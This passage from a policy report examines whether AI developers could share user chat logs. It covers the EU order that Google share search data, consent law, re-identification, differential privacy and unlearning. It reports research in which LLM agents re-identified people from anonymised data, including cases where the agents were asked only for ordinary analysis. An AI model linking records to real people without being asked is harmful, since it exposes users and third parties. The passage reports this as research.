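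### Could a safety label cover commercial sharing?

To prevent this, the agreement limits how members may use what they receive. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. The loosest lets members create synthetic training data to fix "known safety gaps". A developer could classify the outdated law in the Leeds letter as a quality problem or as a safety problem, since bad legal advice can lead to someone losing her job. If developers defined safety broadly enough, they could treat a large part of the ordinary logs as safety-relevant records and exchange them without asking users.

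Information about capabilities can also be commercially valuable. The Forum's 2025 announcement covers "capability advances". A developer that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do tells them something about its next product.

The exchange on copying has the most obvious commercial motive, because developers that jointly prevent copying also protect their prices. According to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, distillation can give a smaller model 80% to 90% of a leading model's performance with far less computing power, which can speed up price competition. Copying is also a real safety concern, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

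To decide whether a record is safety-relevant, developers can ask whether the recipient would still want it if it could be used only to build safety tests and filters. If the recipient wants it for training its general model, the developers should treat it as an ordinary log and ask for consent. Developers can also check the number of records. Out of 100,000 requests for employment letters, perhaps a few dozen involve misuse, so a developer that sends a rival 20,000 of them as safety-relevant records is almost certainly sharing training data.

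## Google's search logs: sharing by order instead of consent

No two AI developers are known to swap ordinary logs, but Google will soon have to give its rivals records of what people in Europe search for and click on. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on the largest digital platforms, requires Google to offer this data to other search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google must first anonymise the searchers' data.

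Google has run a programme for sharing its search logs since March 2024. It attracted one licensee, which bought only a small sample, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, an account of the European Commission's decision in the trade publication PPC Land. On July 16, 2026, the Commission specified what Google must offer instead. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the decision is binding but carries no fine, and that Google must start sharing in January 2027.

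### What Google has to share

To be eligible, a company must run a search engine with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if younger, have raised more than €50 million. Google can turn away companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a state that poses a serious security risk.

AI chatbots that search the web qualify too. The European Commission found that the part of a chatbot that looks things up works like any other search engine, despite Google's objection that chatbots are virtual assistants. Chatbot developers may use the data only to improve search. The Commission's Q&A page, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, rules out using the data to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers or systematically copy Google's results.

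For each search, a recipient gets the query, its language, the type of device and the user's region. It also gets the results Google showed, their order, which ones the user clicked, and how long the user stayed on a clicked page before returning to the results. Google withholds the addresses of advertisers' pages but must share where advertisements appeared and whether people clicked them.

The order covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers into Google Search. It doesn't yet cover Gemini, the Google product whose logs are most like ChatGPT's or Claude's. The Commission considers Gemini another entry point to Google Search but has postponed the terms for sharing its data.

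| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Totals for each query | One record per search |
| Delivery | Quarterly, on average 4.5 months old | Daily, at least seven days old |
| Location | Country | Region, typically 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| Price | €1.6 million to €9.9 million per quarter for the full dataset | Cost of sharing plus a capped return |
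| Distinct queries removed | 90% to 100% | 10% to 20% |

The price covers only the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than Google's cost of capital. Google may charge an additional margin to very large recipients, such as companies with a market value of at least €75 billion, which could include the biggest AI developers. Google had wanted the price to reflect the data's value. Its own estimates of that value ran as high as $20 billion to $25 billion, which suggests that value would give little guidance on what to charge.

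But a price based on cost has a drawback. In Rhodes and colleagues' model, paid sharing helped users because the payment rose with the large company's sales. The Commission's price gives Google little reward of this kind, so its effect is probably closer to that of free sharing.

### The dispute over rare queries

Under Google's earlier rule, a Dublin user's search for "reduced hours lupus employer" would enter the dataset only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. That is very unlikely, because between 80% and 90% of distinct queries over such a period come from a single user. The rule therefore removed nearly all distinct queries but only 30% to 40% of total searches, since popular queries repeat often.

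The experiment at Cliqz showed that a small search engine has most to learn from rare queries. It needs no help with common ones, such as searches for Facebook's home page. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports a figure from the American trial that was cited by Aurélien Mähl of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that stands to receive the data. Of 3.7 million distinct phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google and 4% only on Bing.

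The overall gain to rivals is less certain. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) points out that a search engine also needs crawlers, ranking systems and engineers, and that anonymisation lowers the data's value by removing rare queries. Allcott and colleagues estimate a small gain for Bing, which supports this caution.

But rare queries can also reveal the most about a person. The Commission's method tries to keep them by testing the parts of a query instead of the whole:

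1. Google removes account names, internet addresses, device identifiers and the time of day, but keeps the date.
2. It splits each query into names, addresses, phone numbers and single words. It drops the record unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched with each part. It also drops the longest 5% of distinct queries in each language.
3. It gives the user's region only if at least 1,000 signed-in users with the same language, region and type of device searched that day. Otherwise it gives only the country, and if that group is still too small, it drops the record.
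4. It links a user's searches only in runs of up to three, for instance when she accepts a suggested spelling.

The Dublin query would very probably remain in the shared data, because all four of its words are common. If the user had added her sister's full name, Google would have to drop the record unless more than 50 people had searched for that name.

Words that are each common enough to pass the test can still identify someone in combination, as "headteacher", "lupus" and the name of a village might. Google raised this objection, and Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary, makes it too, though it judges the final rules much safer than the draft published in April. The Commission replies in part that the law requires Google to anonymise the person searching, not the people searched for. The headteacher would still have rights against the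 recipient under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but Google wouldn't have to remove her from the data.

Google told journalists in April that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the draft rules. The Commission says the wider exercise took 10 to 15 engineers at least two months, and that the engineers picked worst cases. The Commission's two experts used a language model to group searches that might have come from the same person. They examined the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups and found none that directly identified anyone.

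Five groups are very few. The experts' report also contained an error that weakened Google's case. It gave a 20% chance of correctly linking very similar queries in groups of 5,000, when the right figure was about 50%. However, Google's two-hour test concerned a draft that required groups of only 50 users, not 1,000. Neither side has shown how many people the final rules would expose.

Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties during the Commission's consultation and confirmed that it had paid several of those who responded. DuckDuckGo wants the data, and its searches were used to test another method. *Anonymizing Search* (Jerome, 2026) describes this method, which removes 7.25% of DuckDuckGo's English-language searches and would remove an estimated 2% at Google's volume.

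In May, Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. Its system would have turned "bus from dundrum to red cow" into "dundrum to red cow", so a rival would no longer learn that the person wanted a bus.

The legal question is whether contracts can count as part of anonymisation. Google argues that the data must be anonymous before it shares them. The Commission relies on technical steps to remove most of the risk of re-identification, and on contracts and audits to make the rest insignificant. CIPL, a policy centre at a law firm, supports sharing search data in *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) but wants the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR to use the same standard. If the courts agree with Google, a recipient's promise not to identify anyone won't make personal data anonymous, and AI developers won't be able to rely on such promises either.

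### Who checks whom

Recipients must keep Google's data in a separate computing environment where nobody can combine it with other records. They may not pass the data on or try to identify users, and they must delete the data after 13 months. Before releasing a model trained on the data, such as a ranking model, a recipient must test whether the model reproduces records in a way that could expose someone.

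An independent auditor checks these promises. Before a recipient gets the full dataset, the auditor must confirm that its safeguards are well designed and that it has a credible plan to develop its own search engine. Another audit within six months tests whether the safeguards work in practice, and further audits follow every year. The Commission can order more audits if it suspects a breach.

Google faces no matching external audit, as Mähl complained in October 2026. Google itself reports what sharing costs and how much data its filters remove. This matters because, as *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* explains, Google has a reason to delay the data or make them less useful. The price brings it very little profit, while good data strengthen its competitors.

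Google's figures can be partly checked. The Commission may audit Google's costs, and Google must tell recipients every quarter what share of queries each filter removed. But recipients can't see the missing queries, so they can't tell whether Google removed too many. When the Commission asked Google for one week of Irish search data in March 2025, it didn't get access until July. It then found inconsistencies and had to wait until September for a corrected dataset.

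Google challenged the order in the EU's General Court in late September 2026. It complained that the order forces it to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). Google also asked the court to suspend the order while the case continues, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), an article in The News International.

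The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December, and preparations continue. Google set November 16 as the first day eligible companies could get samples, which range from a free file of 1,000 rows to 5% of the dataset for companies that have passed the first audit. Google has until January to settle the final price.

### The American remedy

A US court ordered a similar remedy after finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta decided that Google must share some user data and search index information with rivals, and must also supply them with search results. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, according to a later opinion published by the US Department of Justice. The court issued the detailed order in December.

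The American order covers the user data behind two Google systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Glue records queries with their results and users' reactions to them, and RankEmbed helps rank results. Unlike the European order, the American one excludes advertising data. Google must provide the data at marginal cost to "qualified competitors". To qualify, a company must show that it plans to compete in search, meets security standards, accepts audits and poses no risk to national security.

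Google must protect users' privacy before it shares anything, but the judge didn't set the thresholds in his decision. He left the choice of methods to a process that involves a Technical Committee, an independent group of experts. According to KGI's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), a report from a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, the committee will support the remedy's implementation. It will also help the government plaintiffs with enforcement, so it could give them the expertise to question Google's figures. That would partly address DuckDuckGo's complaint about the European arrangement, which relies on the Commission for this scrutiny.

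Google filed its notice of appeal on January 16, 2026, and the plaintiffs have also appealed. No court appears to have ruled on either appeal.

### Compared with a voluntary exchange

Both remedies send data one way, from a dominant company to its rivals, and Google receives little more than its costs. This makes sharing very fresh data less dangerous than it would be in a swap, where each developer could monitor the other. Under the European order, recipients learn about Google without revealing anything about themselves to it.

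The European arrangement relies on anonymisation instead of consent, so users can't refuse to have their searches shared. As with other de-identified records, deleting a search from a Google account presumably won't remove a rival's copy. The user then depends on the recipient to delete the record after 13 months and on the auditor to notice if it doesn't.

The Commission's filters would work much less well on conversations with an AI assistant. If each word had a 1% chance of being too rare to pass, a four-word query would pass 96% of the time, but a 200-word prompt would pass only 13% of the time. A developer could delete just the rare words, but those might be the ones that explain what the user wanted. The Commission was already more cautious with AI Mode, where Google shares only the first query of a session. Applied to an assistant's logs, that rule would remove users' follow-up messages,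 which Kleine Buening and colleagues found to be the useful part.

The cost of supervision would also make a voluntary deal less attractive. The Commission spent more than two years in talks with Google, sent it over 30 requests for information and explained its decision in more than 300 pages. Two willing developers would avoid most of that conflict, but they would still have to build filters, separate the data and pay auditors. In a swap, each would both send and receive records, so each would need checks on what it removed from its own records and how it used the other's. These costs could easily exceed the larger developer's 1.6% gain from full pooling in the earlier 60/40 example.

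Google's resistance is weak evidence about whether other developers would share willingly. By Tsoy and Konstantinov's criterion, a company with 90% of the data would refuse even a full two-way exchange unless the products hardly competed, but two AI developers of similar size could both gain from one. Strong demand for Google's data is also weak evidence, because a company that wants a rival's logs may be unwilling to share its own.

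## What opt-in consent would have to guarantee

Unlike Google, two developers that chose to swap conversations would not be acting under a legal order, so they would need another legal basis, most obviously consent, for giving a user's words to a competitor.

### What the law counts as consent

In the EU, consent is valid only if people give it freely, for a specific purpose, with the information they need, and through an unambiguous act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Under Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a company must also be able to prove that it has consent, keep the request separate from its other terms, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Using health information normally requires explicit consent. Britain, where the subscriber in Leeds lives, kept its own version of these rules after leaving the EU. The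 European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, expects companies to refresh consent at appropriate intervals, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While German Federal Supreme Court Follows*.

Developers could instead try to rely on legitimate interests, as OpenAI does for its own training in Europe. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three steps: the company must identify a lawful and real interest, show that it needs the data and has no less intrusive alternative, and show that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. The last step depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. A ChatGPT user may expect OpenAI to learn from her chats, but she would hardly expect Anthropic to receive them, so consent is a much safer basis.

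Invalid consent would also be a problem for the recipient. The EDPB wants a company that deploys another company's model to check whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data, at least if the model still contains personal data. A developer that trained on a rival's logs would presumably have to check the rival's consent records just as carefully, since one misleading consent screen could invalidate the consent for a whole batch of logs.

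The EU may soon relax these rules. On October 21, 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Companies could then process personal data to develop AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent, though people could object (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, this would make nearly all use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful (*AI*). KIberblick interprets the text differently and expects that companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own. None of this is law yet. Parliament probably won't settle its position until February 2027, and the EU's data protection authorities see no need for a special clause on AI, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification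 Omnibus*.

A second amendment could matter more to a log exchange. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* reports that the Commission had proposed that records without names should not count as personal data for a company that has no means of identifying the people in them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council refused to change the definition of personal data but put a similar rule into a new article on pseudonymised data. Under that rule, how the law treats a shared chat would depend on whether the rival developer can work out who wrote it.

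American rules offer less protection. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and California mostly gives adults a right to opt out of the sale of their data, though many other states require opt-in consent for sensitive information such as health data. California counts an exchange for anything of value as a sale, which would probably include developers swapping logs. Anthropic promises not to sell users' data, so to keep that promise it would need each user to direct it to disclose their chats.

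### Named recipients and a fixed purpose

Suppose the subscriber in Leeds agrees that her developer may send her chats to one named rival, which may use them only to train and test its models. European regulators require roughly this much detail. Developers must name every company that relies on her consent and ask separately for each purpose. "Selected partners" and "improving our services" are too vague. If a third developer joined the exchange, the first two would have to ask everyone again, and each recipient would end up with chats from a different set of users.

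The recipient may also promise not to pass the records on, but it can't always keep that promise. It may hire contractors to label the data or be bought by another company. A court can also intervene. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence. The order applied for about four months. A shared chat could be sought as evidence in lawsuits against two companies instead of one.

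A trained model can also leak conversations it has memorised. The European Data Protection Board therefore considers a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

The limit on how the recipient may use the logs has to rule out pricing, advertising and profiling, partly because one user's consent can otherwise raise the prices others pay. A user can't easily tell whether the recipient respects this limit. If she sees an advertisement for joint supplements, for example, it may come from her shared chats or from something she searched for last week.

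The recipient can also break the limit without meaning to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents an anonymised dataset and a second source with overlapping details. Even when asked only for ordinary analysis, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 linked a record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. Telling agents to respect privacy reduced this but made them worse at the task. An engineer who asks an agent to sort through a rival's chats could get names back, so the recipient should not give such agents access to the web or to its own customer records.

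### Refusing without a penalty

Consent isn't freely given if refusing deprives the user of something she would otherwise have had. In Europe, a developer can't justify penalizing a user for refusing by pointing out that she could use another company's assistant. It has to offer her an equivalent service itself. The same applies if she agrees and later withdraws.

Users can be penalized for refusing consent even without an explicit penalty. From April 2023, ChatGPT had a single setting for chat history and training, so users who refused training also lost their saved conversations. OpenAI later separated the two. A log exchange could similarly penalize refusal by giving users who consent a higher message limit or exclusive access to the model trained on shared logs. Users can compare the published limits of two plans, but would find it hard to compare the quality of two models.

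The developers should therefore give the improved model to everyone. This lets people who refuse to share their records benefit from other people's, which some users may find unfair, but it also makes refusing easier.

### How easily someone could identify the author

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with their names replaced by numbers. Within days, reporters at *The New York Times* identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the data, but copies had already spread.

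Language models have made it cheap to identify people this way. Ko and colleagues took the AOL searches, removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, and picked 40 that were full of recurring places, jobs and interests. From these, an AI agent with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used agents to identify people from profiles on the technology forum Hacker News and from redacted interviews that Anthropic had released, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used artificial interviews built around facts about real people, so that the researchers would know whether each identification was right. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a log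 exchange, testing whether a developer could match anonymous chats to people whose earlier chats it held.

| Study | Text | People identified | Why the rate may differ for other chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | AOL searches | 10 of 40 | Chosen because they held many clues |
| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News profiles | 226 of 338 | Users had originally linked to their real names |
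| Lermen and colleagues | Interviews with scientists | 9 of 33 | They had described research that was often published |
| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews | 47% to 48% with the best models | Based on people with public web pages |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 real interviews | 43, or 3.4% | Counts only matches that could be verified |
| Pham and colleagues | Chats with coding agents | 50% to 75% | Only about 30 users, with many chats each |
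| Pham and colleagues | General chats with OpenAI models | Up to 10% | Users had fewer and more varied chats |

Most of the variation reflects how much else is known about the person. A scientist who describes a project that sounds unpublished may have a paper online with the same description, whereas the subscriber in Leeds has probably published nothing about her sister's working hours. Even a rate as low as 3.4% would make 34,000 people identifiable if a million users consented.

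An attacker can also tell which guesses to trust. Wen and Li found that, for the six strongest models with web search, 18% to 45% of all guessed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names a model had marked as high-confidence.

A rival developer is better placed than a stranger to identify the people in shared chats, because many people use both assistants. Suppose developer A shares chats from 10,000 ordinary users, and 3,000 of them also have accounts with developer B. At the highest rate that Pham and colleagues found for general chats, B could correctly match 300 of them to their accounts. But B would also falsely match about 10% of the 7,000 people it doesn't know, adding 700 wrong matches. At least seven in ten matches would therefore be wrong, and a stranger's chat about debt might be attached to the wrong customer's account. B could require stronger evidence for each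 match, but it would then identify fewer people.

The usual defences against re-identification work poorly. After Wen and Li masked names, places and organisations, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of a sample of interviews that models had identified before masking. Pham and colleagues tried rewriting the chats in a uniform style and removing personal details, but an attacker could still match almost as many users, because one recognisable chat is enough. They also found that matching became harder as the time between the known and unknown chats grew. But holding records back for a year, as competition law may require, wouldn't help much if B had kept its own chats from the same period.

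These results could also determine whether the logs legally count as personal data. Under the Council's text, chats without names might be personal data for a large developer that could match them to accounts, but not for a small company with no users of its own. The GDPR would then be most likely to apply to the developers best placed to use the logs.

### What differential privacy can promise

Differential privacy is the strongest known protection, because it limits what anyone can learn from one person's participation, however much they already know. A computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and any set S of possible results,

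Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that every result is nearly as likely with the subscriber's records as without them, and δ allows for a very small chance that this fails. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that her chats are in the data. Ignoring δ, the result can raise that to at most 73% if ε is 1 and 88% if ε is 2. An ε of 8 provides almost no guarantee, because the limit rises to 99.97%.

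A developer achieves differential privacy by adding random noise to the totals it publishes. If each user counts at most once, a typical error of about 14 in a total is enough for an ε of 0.1. That error hardly changes a total of 4,000 badly rated employment letters, but it makes a total of 12 letters about lupus useless. Differential privacy works well for summaries of large groups, but developers can't train much on those summaries.

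Developers would have to apply differential privacy during training, by limiting how much each record can change the model and adding noise to the combined change. It doesn't work for raw conversations, because a version of a user's chat that would look almost the same whoever had written it would contain nothing worth learning.

Differential privacy makes models much less accurate. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters and an ε of at most 2, and judged it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) rather than each person, so for someone whose chats fill ten passages, the guaranteed ε could be as high as 20. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review, also warns that the guarantees weaken in very large models. Using differential privacy only for a final round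 of training on shared logs would reduce accuracy less, because the model would already have gained most of its abilities from other data.

Low opt-in rates worsen the trade-off between privacy and accuracy under differential privacy. For a given ε, the noise in an average is ten times as large if a tenth as many people take part. Even perfect differential privacy doesn't stop a developer from using other people's chats to predict things about a person.

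### People who never agreed to anything

The subscriber can consent for herself but not for her sister, who may not know that the chat exists, in which case a right to object would not help her. noyb complains that the Council's permission would extend to people who, like the sister, have never been customers of an AI company.

The same text is stricter about sensitive data. According to KIberblick, health information could remain in training data only if it was left there incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A rival developer is a third party, so even under the looser rules, a sender that noticed the mention of the sister's lupus would have to remove it before sharing the chat.

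The letter would be just as useful for training if its details were changed to describe a brother with arthritis whose employer wanted to change his shifts, because the error to learn from is the use of a law that has been replaced. Wen and Li found that swapping identifying details for plausible false ones halved the models' average success at identifying people. Several models treated the contradictions as transcription mistakes and named the person anyway, so substitution reduces the risk to the sister but doesn't remove it.

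Differential privacy protects the sister less than it protects the subscriber. If it is applied to each user's records, it hides what the subscriber's chats add. But if three of the sister's colleagues have also asked an assistant about her, the guarantee for her is about four times weaker, because each user's records are protected separately. The safest rule would be to leave out any chat that describes someone else's life in detail, but this would exclude many of the everyday requests for which logs are most valuable.

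### Taking consent back

The law doesn't guarantee that both companies will forget a user who withdraws consent, though she probably expects them to. Under Article 7, withdrawal doesn't affect the lawfulness of anything done before it, so a company that trained a model on her chats last month did so lawfully. She has a right to ask for her data to be erased, but *Unlearning in LLMs* finds little agreement on how to apply that right to language models.

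Deleting the stored copies is mainly a matter of organisation. The sender can give each shared chat a random number and keep a list matching numbers to accounts. When the subscriber withdraws, the sender tells the recipient which numbers to delete, without revealing who she is. But the list makes re-identification possible, so the sender has to guard it for as long as the exchange lasts.

Removing her data's influence from the trained model is much harder. Retraining the model without her data is certain to work, but for a large model this can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, according to *Unlearning Imperative* (2025). A developer can reduce the cost by splitting the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate component on each, so that one withdrawal requires retraining only one component. But 100 withdrawals scattered at random would very probably affect all 20, and a large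 exchange could expect more than 100 a day.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) studies how accurately this can work when the developer has the trained model, the data to be forgotten and only a small sample of the remaining data. Results for language models have been poor so far. *Unlearning Imperative* notes that models can still produce supposedly deleted information when prompted cleverly. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities kept 21% of what they should have forgotten. That rose to 83% after the models were compressed to 4-bit numbers, a routine way of making them cheaper to run, so the methods had apparently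 hidden most of the information rather than removed it. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models.

Developers could honestly promise something narrower than full erasure. Both would delete the stored chats within 30 days, leave them out of all later training, and retire any model already trained on them by a stated date. Retiring a model works only if the next one doesn't start from it or learn from its answers, and developers often find it convenient to build models in these ways. They should explain all this on the consent screen before the user agrees, because anyone who wants to be able to erase every trace of a conversation ought to refuse.

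### A share of the benefit, and compensation

A subscriber might reasonably ask for something in return, since two companies would profit from her chats. Europe's regulators allow incentives if the company can show that people could still refuse freely. California allows payments that are reasonably related to the value of the data.

Payments to individuals would probably be tiny, for the reasons given earlier, and could persuade people to share logs that expose others. The developers could instead promise something to all their users, such as higher usage limits on free accounts for two years. Users could easily check whether the developers kept that promise, but not whether competition would have raised the limits anyway. A joint promise by competitors would also worry competition authorities, so each developer should make its own.

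Compensation matters most if someone identifies the subscriber or the recipient uses her chats to set the price it charges her. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm, including distress, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the rules without actual damage isn't enough. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for loss of control over one's data alone. California sets fixed damages of very roughly $100 to $800 per person, but only for certain security breaches, not for misuse by a company that received the data properly.

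When two developers share logs, a user whose chat appears online may be unable to prove which company leaked it. The developers should therefore each accept liability for the whole loss and settle between themselves who pays. They could also promise a fixed sum for any proven breach, so that the user doesn't have to calculate damages for embarrassment.

### How many people would agree, and which

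No AI developer appears to publish the share of its users who allow training on their logs, or to ask users about sharing logs with a rival, so the evidence comes from milder requests. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked people who had finished an online health survey whether they wanted to be notified about further surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to be notified, and 96% when they had to tick a box to opt out. The two versions differed in wording as well as default, but the people and the offer were much the same.

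Detailed requests get even fewer acceptances. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested cookie notices on a German website and concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would accept third-party cookies if the notice asked about each purpose separately with nothing selected in advance. Many visitors ignored the notice, which a developer could prevent by asking at a moment when users have to answer. Still, requests that meet the conditions for valid consent tend to get few acceptances.

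Rates like these would rule out some of the deals described earlier. For example, the larger developer would accept a swap of all consented records only if about 58% of users opted in.

The models would also improve less. Suppose two developers have 10 units of logs each, and each one's error rate is again 5% + 10%/√n. Pooling all the logs would cut the error rate from 8.2% to 7.2%. If a tenth of users consent, each developer receives one unit and its error rate falls to 8.0%, which is about a sixth of the possible improvement.

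People who consent also differ from those who don't. Aridor, Che and Salz (2020), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied travel websites after the GDPR took effect. A data company could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could observe those who remained for longer. This is probably because people who used to delete their cookies, and so had appeared in the data as a new user each time, now opted out altogether. If so, their absence made the remaining data easier to use.

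Uneven consent would probably make the exchanged chats less useful. Suppose half of 100,000 conversations are about programming and half are about health, money or trouble at work. If users agree to share 20% of the programming chats but only 2% of the personal ones, the recipient gets 10,000 programming chats and 1,000 personal ones, so 91% are about programming. The recipient could give each personal chat ten times the weight, but it would still have only 1,000 of them. Those would come from people who don't mind a second company reading about their illness or debts, and who may well ask different questions from people who do mind. They may also trust AI more and complain less, in which case the logs would contain fewer of the corrections that make them useful.

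Rewarding people for opting in increases participation but introduces its own bias. WildChat, the collection of general chats that Pham and colleagues used, offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish users' conversations, and gathered millions of them. When Pham and colleagues cleaned the collection, they had to discard many near-identical chats, most of which came from automated programs. An exchange that offered free months in return for logs would need to check for such chats too.

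The sender could measure the bias that opt-in consent introduces, because it has logs from both the users who agreed and those who refused. But telling a rival how the two groups differ would reveal what the sender's customers want. An independent manager could compare the groups and tell the recipient only how much weight to give each type of request.

### Which promises a user can check

To investigate, the subscriber can ask both companies what data they hold about her, but the recipient may be unable to find chats that carry no name, and the Council's text would make it easier for companies to refuse requests they consider excessive. She could also put an invented phrase into a chat and later try to make the rival's model complete it. If the model did, she would have good evidence that her chat had reached the rival, but she would learn almost nothing if it didn't.

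| Guarantee | What could break it | Can the user observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipients, no onward transfer | Contractors, takeovers, court orders, memorised text | The names, but not later transfers |
| Training and testing only | Use for prices, advertisements or profiles | No; she sees an offer but not the reason for it |
| No worse service for refusing | Lower limits or a weaker model | Published limits, but hardly the quality of the model |
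| Protection of people she mentions | Details that remain after names are gone | No, and the people mentioned can't either |
| Resistance to re-identification | Matching with public pages or the rival's accounts | Only if someone uses or publishes her identity |
| Withdrawal from copies and models | Forgotten copies, failed unlearning, successor models | That the setting is off, but not that the data are gone |
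| A share of the benefit | Later price rises, or gains that would have come anyway | Payments and limits, but not what she would have had without the exchange |
| Compensation for breach | Hidden breaches, disputes over who caused them | The written promise, but not a breach that nobody reports |

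## Whether developers would keep their promises with no body to check them

Developers in a log exchange would promise each other to contribute the agreed records honestly, and they would promise users to use those records only as the consent screen said. Consent concerns the promise to users, who mostly can't see whether a developer keeps it. Dishonesty between developers also affects users, because someone who gives up some privacy so that assistants will improve gets little in return if her developer's rival sends worthless records.

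### Ways to cheat a partner

Suppose developer A owes developer B 1,000 employment letters, half of which users liked and half of which they disliked. A can withhold the most useful ones, for instance by sending disliked letters that users left uncorrected and keeping those in which users rewrote a paragraph. It can send poor records, such as near-duplicates, prompts from automated programs or conversations that its own model invented. It can also corrupt records, for example by changing a user's correction so that it again cites a law that has been replaced. B's model would then learn the mistake.

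B can find duplicates with a simple program, and its staff might notice altered corrections by reading a sample, but B can't see what A withheld.

The models of pooling mostly assume that this problem doesn't exist. Tsoy and Konstantinov, for example, suppose that firms know how many records their competitors have and what those records are like. But in the earlier example with γ = 0.8, the larger developer agreed to pool only if the smaller one brought more than about 39% of the data, so a developer with 35% has a good reason to claim 40%.

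### Claims that nobody can verify

The same problem arises when firms exchange information about their costs. Ziv (1993) proved in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem* that firms that can mislead their rivals will always do so. Suppose two developers compete in quantities with γ = 0.5, and A's unit cost is 30 while B's is 10. If B knows A's cost, A earns 642. If A convinces B that its cost is only 10, B expects a tougher competitor and sells 36 units instead of 38.7, which raises A's profit to 676. A would claim a low cost whatever its real cost was, so B has no reason to believe it.

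Ziv's remedy is to make a firm give up money when it claims to have a low cost. In the example, being believed is worth 48 to A if its cost is really 10, but only 34 if its cost is really 30, because A sells more units when its cost is low. If A gives up 40 when it makes the claim, B can conclude that the claim is true. When both firms make claims, they can pay each other instead of wasting the money, which makes honest claims much cheaper. However, a competition authority would probably be suspicious of rivals that paid each other while discussing their costs.

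*Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2014) relays two of Ziv's reasons for doubting that firms could check each other. Cost figures come from internal accounts that no outsider audits, and a contract that punishes false reports may break antitrust law.

Goltsman and Pavlov also show that a mediator can sometimes get firms to be honest without verifying anything. In their example, each of two firms has either low or high costs, and a low-cost firm always produces as much as it can. The firms report privately to the mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that pretends to have low costs still gets its rival to produce less, but it no longer finds out how much the rival will produce.

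With a capacity of 0.9 units and a 70% chance that the rival has low costs, lying nearly doubles a high-cost firm's expected profit if the firms make their announcements directly, but reduces that profit by about 10% if they use the mediator. If the chance that the rival has low costs is 60%, lying raises expected profit even with the mediator.

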